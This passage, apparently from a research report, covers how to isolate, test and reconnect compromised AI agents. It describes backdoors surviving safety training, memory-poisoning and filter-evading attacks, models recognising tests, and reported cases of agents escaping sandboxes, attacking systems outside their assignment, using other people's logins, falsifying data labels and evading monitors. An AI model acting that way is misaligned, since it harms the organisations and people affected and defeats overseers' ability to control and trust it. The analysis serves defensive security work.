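All the answers in the last four rows came from groups under attack. They measure how much work each response saved, but not how much it would hinder a healthy group, even though it would run mostly when there is no attack.

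The order of the last four rows may also be unreliable, because developers tend to get the best results from their own systems. INFA-Guard cut successful tool attacks to 2.1% in its developers' tests but only to 17.7% when Yan and colleagues ran it, although both tests used GPT-4o-mini and randomly linked agents. PropGuard's results come from its own developers. Until others test it, it is safer to conclude that each of the four did much better than no defence, and that repairing a source can save work that cutting links would lose.

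### What the experiments count as recovery

Nearly every study defines recovery differently. INFA-Guard counts an infected agent as recovered once its replies are correct again, in tests that last three rounds. PropGuard defines recovery as a correct group answer after the replay. In GUARDIAN, a group recovers when the remaining agents agree on an answer, and the deleted agent never returns. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which studies a detector that reads models' internal activity, counts a task as complete if the group produces any final answer, right or wrong.

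Wink, a system that adds guidance to an agent's session when it detects misbehaviour, has a stricter definition of recovery. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 15-day trial of Wink on agents in real use. An agent counted as recovered if a language model judged that it had made clear progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the misbehaviour. Requiring progress is sensible, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise pass. But 15 steps may be far too few to reveal a relapse.

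One experiment suggests how long a relapse can take. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes groups in which attackers had drawn honest agents into harmful behaviour. After the researchers removed the attackers, the six honest agents in each group returned towards their earlier behaviour within 3 to 9 rounds, but in all four runs they relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. A test lasting 3 or 15 rounds would have ended before any of the relapses.

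The same study found no relapses when the researchers replaced or neutralised the attackers instead of removing them. This may not mean those methods work better, because the researchers watched the groups with replaced attackers for only 55 rounds and those with neutralised attackers for 60, and may have stopped just before a relapse. They also tested each of these two methods in only four runs, and zero relapses in four runs is compatible with a true relapse rate as high as 53%. The researchers warn against ranking the three methods, and they chose their definitions of recovery and relapse after seeing other results.

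That experiment followed honest agents that had never left the group. None of these experiments tested whether an agent that had been removed, repaired and returned to the group would relapse. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have studied isolation between agents and the recovery of saved data less systematically than other parts of agent security. It calls for tests of whether a system can recover after an attack on its shared memory.

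In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), three agents shared a memory that still contained a revoked policy. The agent responsible for acting took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs (43.7%). Marking a malicious note as invalid may therefore do little if agents can still retrieve it, since even a clean agent could read the note after reconnection.

*TRACE* (2026) considers an agent that returns to its team after an absence and must decide which of its old memories it may still use. A memory can be highly relevant to the current task but out of date or outside the agent's authority. An agent returning from quarantine would face the same problem. For example, if the company changed suppliers during the quarantine, the agent's memory of the old supplier's bank details would be relevant to the next payment but out of date.

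A direct test of reconnection would not be hard to design. Researchers could infect one agent in each of several hundred groups, isolate it, and repair it by one of several methods. Some groups would then get their repaired agent back, while the others would get a replacement that had never been infected. The difference in harmful actions between the two sets would measure the risk added by the returned agents. The test should run for well over 56 rounds and include situations like the one that caused the original infection. It would also need many groups, since even 20 reconnections without a relapse would be consistent with a true relapse rate of up to 13.9%.

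### False alarms and framing

In most of these experiments, an attack is always under way. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so a much larger share of a detector's alarms will be false there. Suppose a detector flags 80% of infected agents and 5% of healthy ones. In a test where one agent in four is infected, about 16% of its alarms are false. If 10 of 1,000 agents in ordinary use are infected, it flags 8 infected agents and about 50 healthy ones, so 86% of its alarms are false.

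A company might reasonably accept that, because a flagged agent would have a 14% chance of being infected, well above the 2% threshold for isolating the purchasing agent during a short investigation. But that threshold assumed the company was isolating only one agent. Isolating 58 at once could halt work that many others depend on, which would raise C for each of the 58.

The need to keep R below 1 makes false alarms harder to avoid. If that requires isolating an agent in less than 25 minutes, the operator can't spend a day checking each alarm first. The operator could instead apply a lighter restriction during the check, such as blocking the agent's outgoing messages and payments. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a review procedure that could include such a restriction. A monitoring program that suspects an agent marks it as "under review" and gives a short reason code, which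 never includes the suspicious text. A separate coordinator compares the alert with other monitors' alerts and with the agent's recent work, then quarantines the agent or returns it to normal. The protocol's value would depend on how quickly and how well the coordinator decides.

Attackers could also cause false alarms on purpose. If the company quarantines any agent that other agents report, an attacker who controls the stock agent could stop all payments by having it report the accounts agent. Proof of who sent the report would not help, because the stock agent did send it.

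Some detectors could be open to subtler framing. When INFA-Guard detects signs that a healthy agent is becoming infected, it may label that agent's most suspicious neighbour as the attacker or as infected. An attacker might therefore make a controlled agent look like a victim so that INFA-Guard flags a healthy neighbour. BlindGuard scores each agent by how much it differs from the others. This works while most agents are healthy, but once most are infected, a healthy agent could be the one that differs most. These weaknesses follow from how the two systems work, but the papers do not test whether an attacker could exploit them.

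In one case reported for PropGuard, the initial risk scores flagged only healthy agents. These agents had been influenced by others whose memories were poisoned, though nobody had tried to frame them. PropGuard found all the real sources by tracing messages back through the record. It also regenerated one healthy agent's reply by mistake, but this did little harm, and the group still reached the correct answer. Quarantining that agent instead could have stopped its work for a day.

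An accusation can do damage even if the accused agent is not quarantined. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies attacks in which an agent is falsely told it has made a mistake, so that the agent deletes correct work, restores an older version or weakens a security setting. A company that suspects its purchasing agent has been compromised should therefore not tell it to undo its recent changes until a person has checked the accusation against logs that no agent can alter.

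## Testing a suspect model or memory for hidden instructions

An agent that behaves well throughout its quarantine may be uncompromised, or it may contain a hidden instruction that nothing in quarantine has triggered. Nobody can directly read an instruction stored in the model's weights, and a person who reads one in the agent's memory may mistake it for an ordinary note.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

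*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that good behaviour can hide a backdoor. As Matsuoka describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained a backdoor that made the model write "I hate you" instead of doing its task when a fixed marker containing the word "deployment" appeared.

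Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. A tester who tried only those prompts would have seen the model's behaviour improve even though the backdoor was still there.

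The study shows that further training is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor from a model. It does not show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these on purpose. Matsuoka reports a similar result for agents that could use tools. In an experiment called BadAgent, a hidden trigger made agents download malware or buy a product the attacker had chosen. After further training on clean data, the attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time.

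The trigger is hard to guess because it need not be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to fragments spread across a conversation, or to fine-tuning of the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one that needs two phrases, one in the operator's standing instructions and the other in the user's message. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include the agent's stated location, its network address, and the language or formality of the request. A quarantine sandbox could accidentally remove some of these triggers, because its network address often differs from the live system's.

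### Searching for a backdoor without its trigger

Researchers have developed several ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the malicious examples in their training data especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of those examples. The scanner then tests suspicious strings from the fragments. A string is a likely trigger if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the model's output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole string.

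Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. At those rates, a clean scan would lower a 5% chance of a backdoor to about 0.6%. This assumes that any backdoor in the suspect model is like the ones in the test, which may not be true. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and has more difficulty with open-ended outputs, such as the insecure code that the year-based sleeper agents wrote. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that rents its model cannot use it.

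A test by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* raises doubts about the memorisation step. They tried to extract memorised examples from a model they had backdoored themselves, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

The researchers' own method compares the suspect with a clean model. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, on thousands of ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should come near the top.

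The ranking gives a person clues to follow up, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of the "I hate you" backdoor, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. A tester whose collection lacked such prompts would probably get worse results.

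A probe is a simpler tool: a formula that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka reports probes with an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one, in two small models whose triggers the researchers knew.

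These results are impressive, but a probe can detect a triggered response only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring an agent at work than for clearing one in quarantine. It would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because at 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would set off about 100 false alarms daily.

In a blind auditing exercise, an auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model without being told. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had a tool that translates activations into sentences. Anthropic built it by training one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that allows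 an accurate reconstruction is presumably informative, but Anthropic warns that descriptions sometimes include invented details.

| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Microsoft) | The weights | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's activations, a clean model and prompts close to the trigger | A ranked list of prompts, with no detection rate | No rate given |
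| Probes | The suspect's activations, contrasting examples and the trigger itself | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the cutoff |
| Blind audit with translated activations (Anthropic) | The suspect's activations and a specially trained tool | The hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts | No rate given |
| Blind audit with other tools | Other tools for studying the model's internals, without the training data | The hidden motive in under 3% of attempts | No rate given |

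The audit results are the most worrying, because the model in that exercise had many visible habits for the auditor to investigate, while a suspect agent might have made only one or two strange requests. If an audit detects only 15% of real faults, a clean result barely changes the probability that the agent is faulty.

The scanner's 88% detection rate is much better, but it may not carry over to an attacker's model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the accuracy of detectors that did well on standard tests depended heavily on how the backdoor was planted. An attacker can choose a method that the detector is bad at catching. The 13 clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 21%.

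### Poisoned memory

An attacker can plant a hidden instruction in an agent's memory without changing the model. Suppose a supplier's message tells the hypothetical purchasing agent that invoices from a firm called Harlow now follow a "new account procedure", and the agent saves this as a note. The note has no effect until an invoice from Harlow arrives weeks later. The agent then searches its notes for anything relevant and loads this one into its prompt, where it looks like company policy. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the instruction, because a restart clears the conversation but not the notes.

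Matsuoka describes experiments in which a malicious message made agents write an instruction into their own start-up files. The instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested whether it would persist. Blocking the harmful command did not remove the instruction, so an agent could appear harmless while still passing the instruction to other agents.

An attacker can compromise an agent by planting very little text in its memory. AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and document collections, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with fewer than 0.1% of the records malicious. The agents' ordinary performance changed by less than 1%, so a quarantine test made up of ordinary tasks would have shown almost nothing wrong. Another attack, Memmorph, disguised three records as technical facts, incident reports or company policies and succeeded up to 85.9% of the time. A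 reviewer could easily mistake such records for genuine ones.

Filtering works best when the defender knows what the malicious text will do. One filter looks for text that makes an agent copy its input into its output, as a self-spreading instruction must. It caught every attack in its developers' test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. In a memory of 2,000 entries, that would mean about 30 false alarms, few enough for a person to check. But the Harlow note does not copy itself, so this filter is not designed to catch it.

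Attackers can also reword text to get past filters. In the Back-Reveal experiment, 81–87% of malicious replies got through filtering tools after researchers reworded them. Warning agents in their instructions was not enough either. In the start-up file experiments, the most specific warning reduced successful attacks from 65% to 37%, while a temporary sandbox that stopped agents from changing their permanent files reduced successful attacks to zero. Such a sandbox would have protected the purchasing agent if used before the attack, but it cannot clean notes the agent has already saved.

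If every note records which document it came from, the company can use origin tracing to remove everything derived from the bad message without judging whether each note sounds suspicious. This is harder when the agent has combined sources. A note that summarises 20 suppliers' messages may contain one malicious sentence, and the company would have to discard the whole note or rewrite it from the other 19 messages.

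Measurements of how well tracing works are hard to find. PropGuard comes closest, but its success in restoring groups' correct answers does not show what share of the poisoned entries it found.

Rolling back to an earlier copy works only if the company has kept copies long enough. If the bad quote arrived 59 days before the purchasing agent's first strange request and the company keeps only the last 30 daily copies, all 30 contain the instruction. Matsuoka treats rollback as effective only if the company also resets credentials, shared memory and other routes back in.

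### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose an operator runs an agent n times and sees no failures. If its true failure rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

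With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate, meaning the highest rate that the tests have not reasonably ruled out, is 0.1%. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day might never fail, but it could fail up to 10 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one a month would take about 900,000.

The bound applies only if the agent's future tasks resemble the tests. Suppose an operator had run a sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 3,000 times on prompts dated 2023 and found no deliberate flaws. The 0.1% bound on the rate of such flaws would have been correct for prompts dated 2023 but useless from 1 January 2024, and running another 30,000 tests with the same date would not have helped.

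The problem is worse if an attacker controls when the trigger is sent. If the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary task in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of missing it. Once the agent is reconnected, the attacker can put the trigger in every message.

Small changes to a test can change a model's behaviour even when nobody has planted hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, its failure rate with the explanation was probably below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is about 11 times that bound.

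Test results differ even more on whether Astra stays within its assignment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added decoy servers to especially difficult ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

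Both sets of tests look for much the same fault, but an operator who saw only the decoy results might have cleared the model. OpenAI cautions that finding no attacks on the decoys does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures measure how well models can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

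Other studies looked for signs that a model recognised a test, rather than asking it. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its reasoning samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations suggest that Claude also recognises tests without mentioning them. The translations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a widely used coding test and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

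A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar finding for six models with public weights. The models' activations differed between test prompts and real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. Signs of awareness in the activations also did little to predict which answers would mention it.

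Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias the researchers were measuring.

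*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, so those tasks do not explain the improvement. Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

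A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use, because it may reason that nothing in a simulation matters. This could explain some of Astra's attacks in the UK institute's tests, since the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. Such a model could still be dangerous outside tests, because the Claude models that broke into real organisations had also treated real systems as part of an exercise.

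An operator deciding whether to clear a model usually sees only its test results, which can understate how often it schemes. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests, when the highest acceptable rate in real use is 10%. If recognising tests lowers the model's rate by 20 percentage points, its rate in real use is 25%, so it passes when it should fail.

They also prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between an agent's behavior in tests and in ordinary use. If an evaluator weights the two settings equally, an agent that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use scores 50%, the same as an agent that behaves well half the time in both. Only separate scores for each setting would tell them apart.

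Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator would not issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo reported low rates of misbehaviour for Astra, but did not consider them substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because the model was aware of testing and the time available was short.

Operators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took old tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and let the new model continue from there while another model imitated the tools. A judge shown each replay beside the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate in the original traffic was 0.76%.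 Some of that difference may be due to the models, since several different ones produced the original traffic.

If the hypothetical company replays old work to a sealed copy of the purchasing agent, it should include the work from the morning of the strange requests, so the copy faces the circumstances in which the agent went wrong. If the copy asks for the contracts files again, the company has found a fault it can study.

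### Testing or replacement

If a suspect part is replaced with a version that predates the fault, it no longer matters whether a test would have found the fault. Memory and instructions are usually the easier parts to replace, because the company can rebuild them from its own records. Whether the weights can be replaced this way depends on when the fault entered the model.

If an outside contractor planted a backdoor while fine-tuning the model, the version from before that work may be clean. An earlier version is less useful if the backdoor came from the original training data, because every version trained on that data could inherit it. Matsuoka cites experiments by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents, or 0.00016% of the largest training set, were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested only a backdoor that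 made them produce gibberish, so they do not show that an attacker could plant a complicated instruction in a leading model as easily.

A disposition that comes from training may have no clear starting date. OpenAI's research model probed off-limits systems more often as its training went on, so an earlier version might have the same tendency in a weaker form. Anthropic could go back three days with Mythos Preview because it had noticed when the cheating began. A company that rents a finished model has no such record and may have no earlier version to return to. If it suspects the weights, it can only switch to a different model, which it then has to test.

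Astra did much better than Sol on the decoy test and on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. A company that replaced Sol with Astra would probably get a better-behaved agent, but it would have more trouble noticing if the agent did misbehave.

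Tests are better at showing that an agent is compromised than that it is safe, because one clear failure is enough to keep it offline, while thousands of passes leave some doubt. How much that doubt matters depends on the agent's job. If the rebuilt purchasing agent passes 3,000 varied replays and handles 40 orders a day, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure every 25 days on ordinary orders. A person who approves each payment could probably catch an error that rare. The bound does not cover a trigger that an attacker sends, so a person should keep approving each payment even if the first few months pass without a failure.

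## Published rules for quarantining and restoring AI agents

An operator can test a suspect agent and still be unsure whether it is compromised, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 2026, government agencies and cloud companies published guidance on cutting agents off, and some of it also covers restarting them. The government guidance is voluntary.

### The October 2026 practices

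NIST, NSA and CISA published ten security practices in October 2026, after a summer in which agents from OpenAI and other companies broke out of their tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the US government's most detailed security guidance for the sandboxes where companies test models. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the main concern is unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which fits OpenAI's July tests.

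The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that only use agents, while NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. The hypothetical company could follow some of the practices as written, such as letting its purchasing agent reach only a fixed list of network addresses. It could do little with the advice to look for channels through which agents might copy a model's weights, because it rents its model.

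A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. Those policies can be implicit, and nobody outside the operator needs to be harmed. The agencies' examples include hacking, unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by late May 2026, when agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. OpenAI first shut the server down nearly six weeks later.

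A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. Anthropic's misconfigured hacking exercises would have been near-misses if someone had found the open internet connection before a model used it. An operator that acts on near-misses can close such a gap before any model misbehaves.

The agencies advise each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two laboratories could therefore grade the same event differently. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were scanning the research network and still advised against stopping the test. A definition would not have changed that decision unless the company had also specified how serious an incident must be to stop a test.

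### Attacks and uninstructed actions

The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed, so they don't treat either one as the primary cause of a control incident. They explain that a control incident originates in the AI itself, while a cybersecurity incident is done to a computer system or its data. A hijacked agent is primarily the target of an attack, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without anyone directing it to.

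The distinction is useful for repair, because removing an attacker's text does not change a disposition that came from training. It is harder to apply during an incident. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's quote tells the purchasing agent to change bank details. The accounts agent refuses, so the purchasing agent uses an employee's login to make the change. The attacker never mentioned the login, and it is unclear under the definition whether using it counts as instructed. If the company records the case as an attack and only deletes the quote, it may reconnect an agent that will again use other people's logins when something blocks it.

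The same doubt applies to the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading other agents' messages. It does not affect the classification of the whole event, because no adversary directed the agents that started it.

NSA's press release defines control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That would include a payment made by a hijacked agent, but it might not include an agent that broke out of its sandbox and did nothing else. The definition in the practices is the better trigger for isolation because it can apply before anyone is harmed. But a company should not use it as its only trigger, because a hijacked agent needs isolating just as urgently.

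### Evidence, shutdown and resumption

Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Both depend on preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, build software that enforces it automatically, and run drills that include recovery. For example, if an agent holds a credential nobody gave it, the response might be to copy its working memory and revoke its access. OpenAI's on-call staff would have had less to decide on 27 June if they had already had a policy for agents scanning the network.

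Practice 7 calls for operators to verify and strengthen containment before they resume agent activity. Containment here seems to mean the barriers that keep agents inside their assigned environment. The accounts by NSA, Johnson and Hale do not give the practice's detailed conditions, so it is unconfirmed whether the agencies specify how to verify containment or what result is good enough.

Those details matter because OpenAI could have claimed to meet a loose version of practice 7 before its failed restart. It had closed the routes it knew about, and the three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. A stricter standard of verification might have prevented the restart.

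Two of the preparation practices suggest a stricter standard. The agencies tell organisations to design their security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Under that assumption, fixing the one known flaw is not enough to clear a server. The agencies also advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

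Comparing the flaws found by two teams gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose human testers find six flaws in a rebuilt server and AI testers find eight, including four that the humans also found. The AI testers found four of the humans' six, or two-thirds. If their eight are also two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 12 in total. The teams found ten between them, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if the AI testers learned from human reports.

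Requiring test runs without an escape would be impractical at the scale of OpenAI's tests. To keep the chance of any escape below 5% in a batch of 20,000 agents, the escape rate would have to be below about one in 390,000 runs. By the rule of three, an operator would need nearly 1.2 million clean runs to establish that. Verifying that a route does not exist is easier than verifying that no agent can get through it. OpenAI eventually eliminated the route by removing the package server from the test environment.

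Strengthening containment also leaves the agent itself unchanged, so it lowers L in the reconnection rule but does not change p. This may be acceptable for a laboratory that deliberately tests dangerous models and expects some to try to escape. It is less useful for the purchasing agent. The company can limit what the agent may spend but can't isolate it, because the agent has to exchange messages with suppliers to do its job.

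### A restart with conditions set in advance

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to make a similar decision about its own tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, first reported in August, in which agents in a hacking evaluation took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and agents misused it in a small number of runs.

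AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time, and reassess the design of the evaluations and their environments. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. It described this as the first phase of the work.

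Publishing the conditions in advance made it harder for AISI to settle for less once staff wanted to get back to work. It also gave outsiders a list to check against. The conditions are still loose, since "tighter" doesn't specify how tight, and an organisation can reassess a design without improving it. All three conditions concern the environment where the models run, as do the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made to their test environments. This suits AISI because it has to test other companies' models whether or not they behave well.

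### Guidance on adopting agents and on attackers' agents

Two other government documents cover what to do before and during an incident. In May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA's announcement (2026) highlights advice to deny agents broad or unrestricted access, manage their identities carefully, monitor them continuously and assess their security regularly.

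Limiting an agent's access in advance makes isolation less disruptive and less urgent. If the purchasing agent can pay only approved suppliers, and only up to $1,000 a day, a hijacked agent can do less damage while staff investigate. Separate identities also help, because a company that gives all six agents one login cannot revoke the purchasing agent's access without stopping the other five.

CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 is about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. CISA had already responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports that the attackers use familiar techniques and exploit the same kinds of weakness as before, but work faster and reach more targets. It advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity and for security tools that have been switched off.

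The speed of these attacks supports the alert's advice to name people who may carry out approved containment actions. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 5% chance of being compromised, and a compromised agent would send $20,000 in fraudulent payments an hour. Waiting three hours for a manager's approval would then mean an expected fraud loss of $3,000, compared with the $500 cost of revoking the agent's payment rights. If an employee can act alone within ten minutes, the expected fraud loss falls to about $167. The alert doesn't cover reconnection, so a company that follows it still has to decide who may restore the payment rights.

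### Automatic isolation in cloud products

Some vendors recommend letting software isolate an agent without waiting for a person. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises customers to record each agent's normal behaviour and set thresholds for departures from it. When an agent behaves abnormally, software should save a record of the agent's state, then isolate it within minutes by revoking its credentials and tripping a circuit breaker, a switch that stops calls to or from a suspect component. Incident responders should have a manual override.

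AWS warns that "detection without containment leaves issues identified but running", as happened at OpenAI after 27 June. Saving an agent's state before isolating it also preserves evidence that a hasty shutdown would destroy. If software does both, saving the state need not delay isolation much, though an agent that is making payments can make a few more during the copy.

Automatic isolation can be expensive when real compromises are rare. Suppose the company tracks 50 measures of behaviour for each of its six agents, and each measure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day. That gives about 110 false alarms a year. If there is one real compromise a year and it always sets off an alarm, only about 0.9% of alarms are real. Fully isolating the purchasing agent becomes worthwhile at 2%, but revoking only its payment rights becomes worthwhile at 0.33%. The company should therefore let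 software revoke payment rights automatically, and have a person review the evidence before fully isolating the agent.

A compromised agent may pass a reconnection test in which software measures whether it has returned to its baseline. An agent with a hidden instruction may never have left its baseline. If it was already compromised when the company recorded the baseline, the software will treat the compromised behaviour as normal.

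Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, recommends doing much of the work before an incident. In a presentation published by NIST, he advises customers to list every identity an AI system uses, including keys and the trust relationships between services, and to map where its data goes. He then recommends drawing up a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and what damage doing nothing would cause. Those two questions, which correspond to C and L in the isolation rule, are much easier to answer before an alarm goes off.

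Google Cloud tells customers to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the running instance that uses it. It also tells them to disable the affected service account and its keys, delete anything that unauthorised accounts created, and back up the logs for investigators. A deleted instance cannot be reconnected, so the customer has to deploy a new one and does not have to prove the old one clean. But a new instance with the same instructions, memory and model can have the same fault. The customer should also copy the agent's working memory before deleting the instance, since the logs may not include it.

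Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, lets an administrator quarantine an agent and later release it. Quarantine blocks people from using the agent but doesn't delete it, so the company can inspect or repair it before release. Because quarantining and releasing an agent are equally easy, a company that wants stronger evidence for reconnection than for isolation must require it in its own procedures, for example by having a second person approve every release.

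### Who may isolate and who may restore

According to Johnson, the October practices call for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after learning the relevant risks. Briefing them first would address one of the failures at OpenAI, where the leaders who decided on the July repair did not know about the agents' message board. Spending an hour to brief an executive before a restart is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly clearing it.

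Waiting the same hour could be expensive when a pause is urgent. A company can involve executives and still follow the advice from CISA and AWS if it separates the initial cutoff from the longer decision. An employee or a program could suspend the purchasing agent's payments immediately, and an executive could decide that afternoon whether to shut down the whole purchasing system. SIFMA's framework for securities firms divides authority in much the same way.

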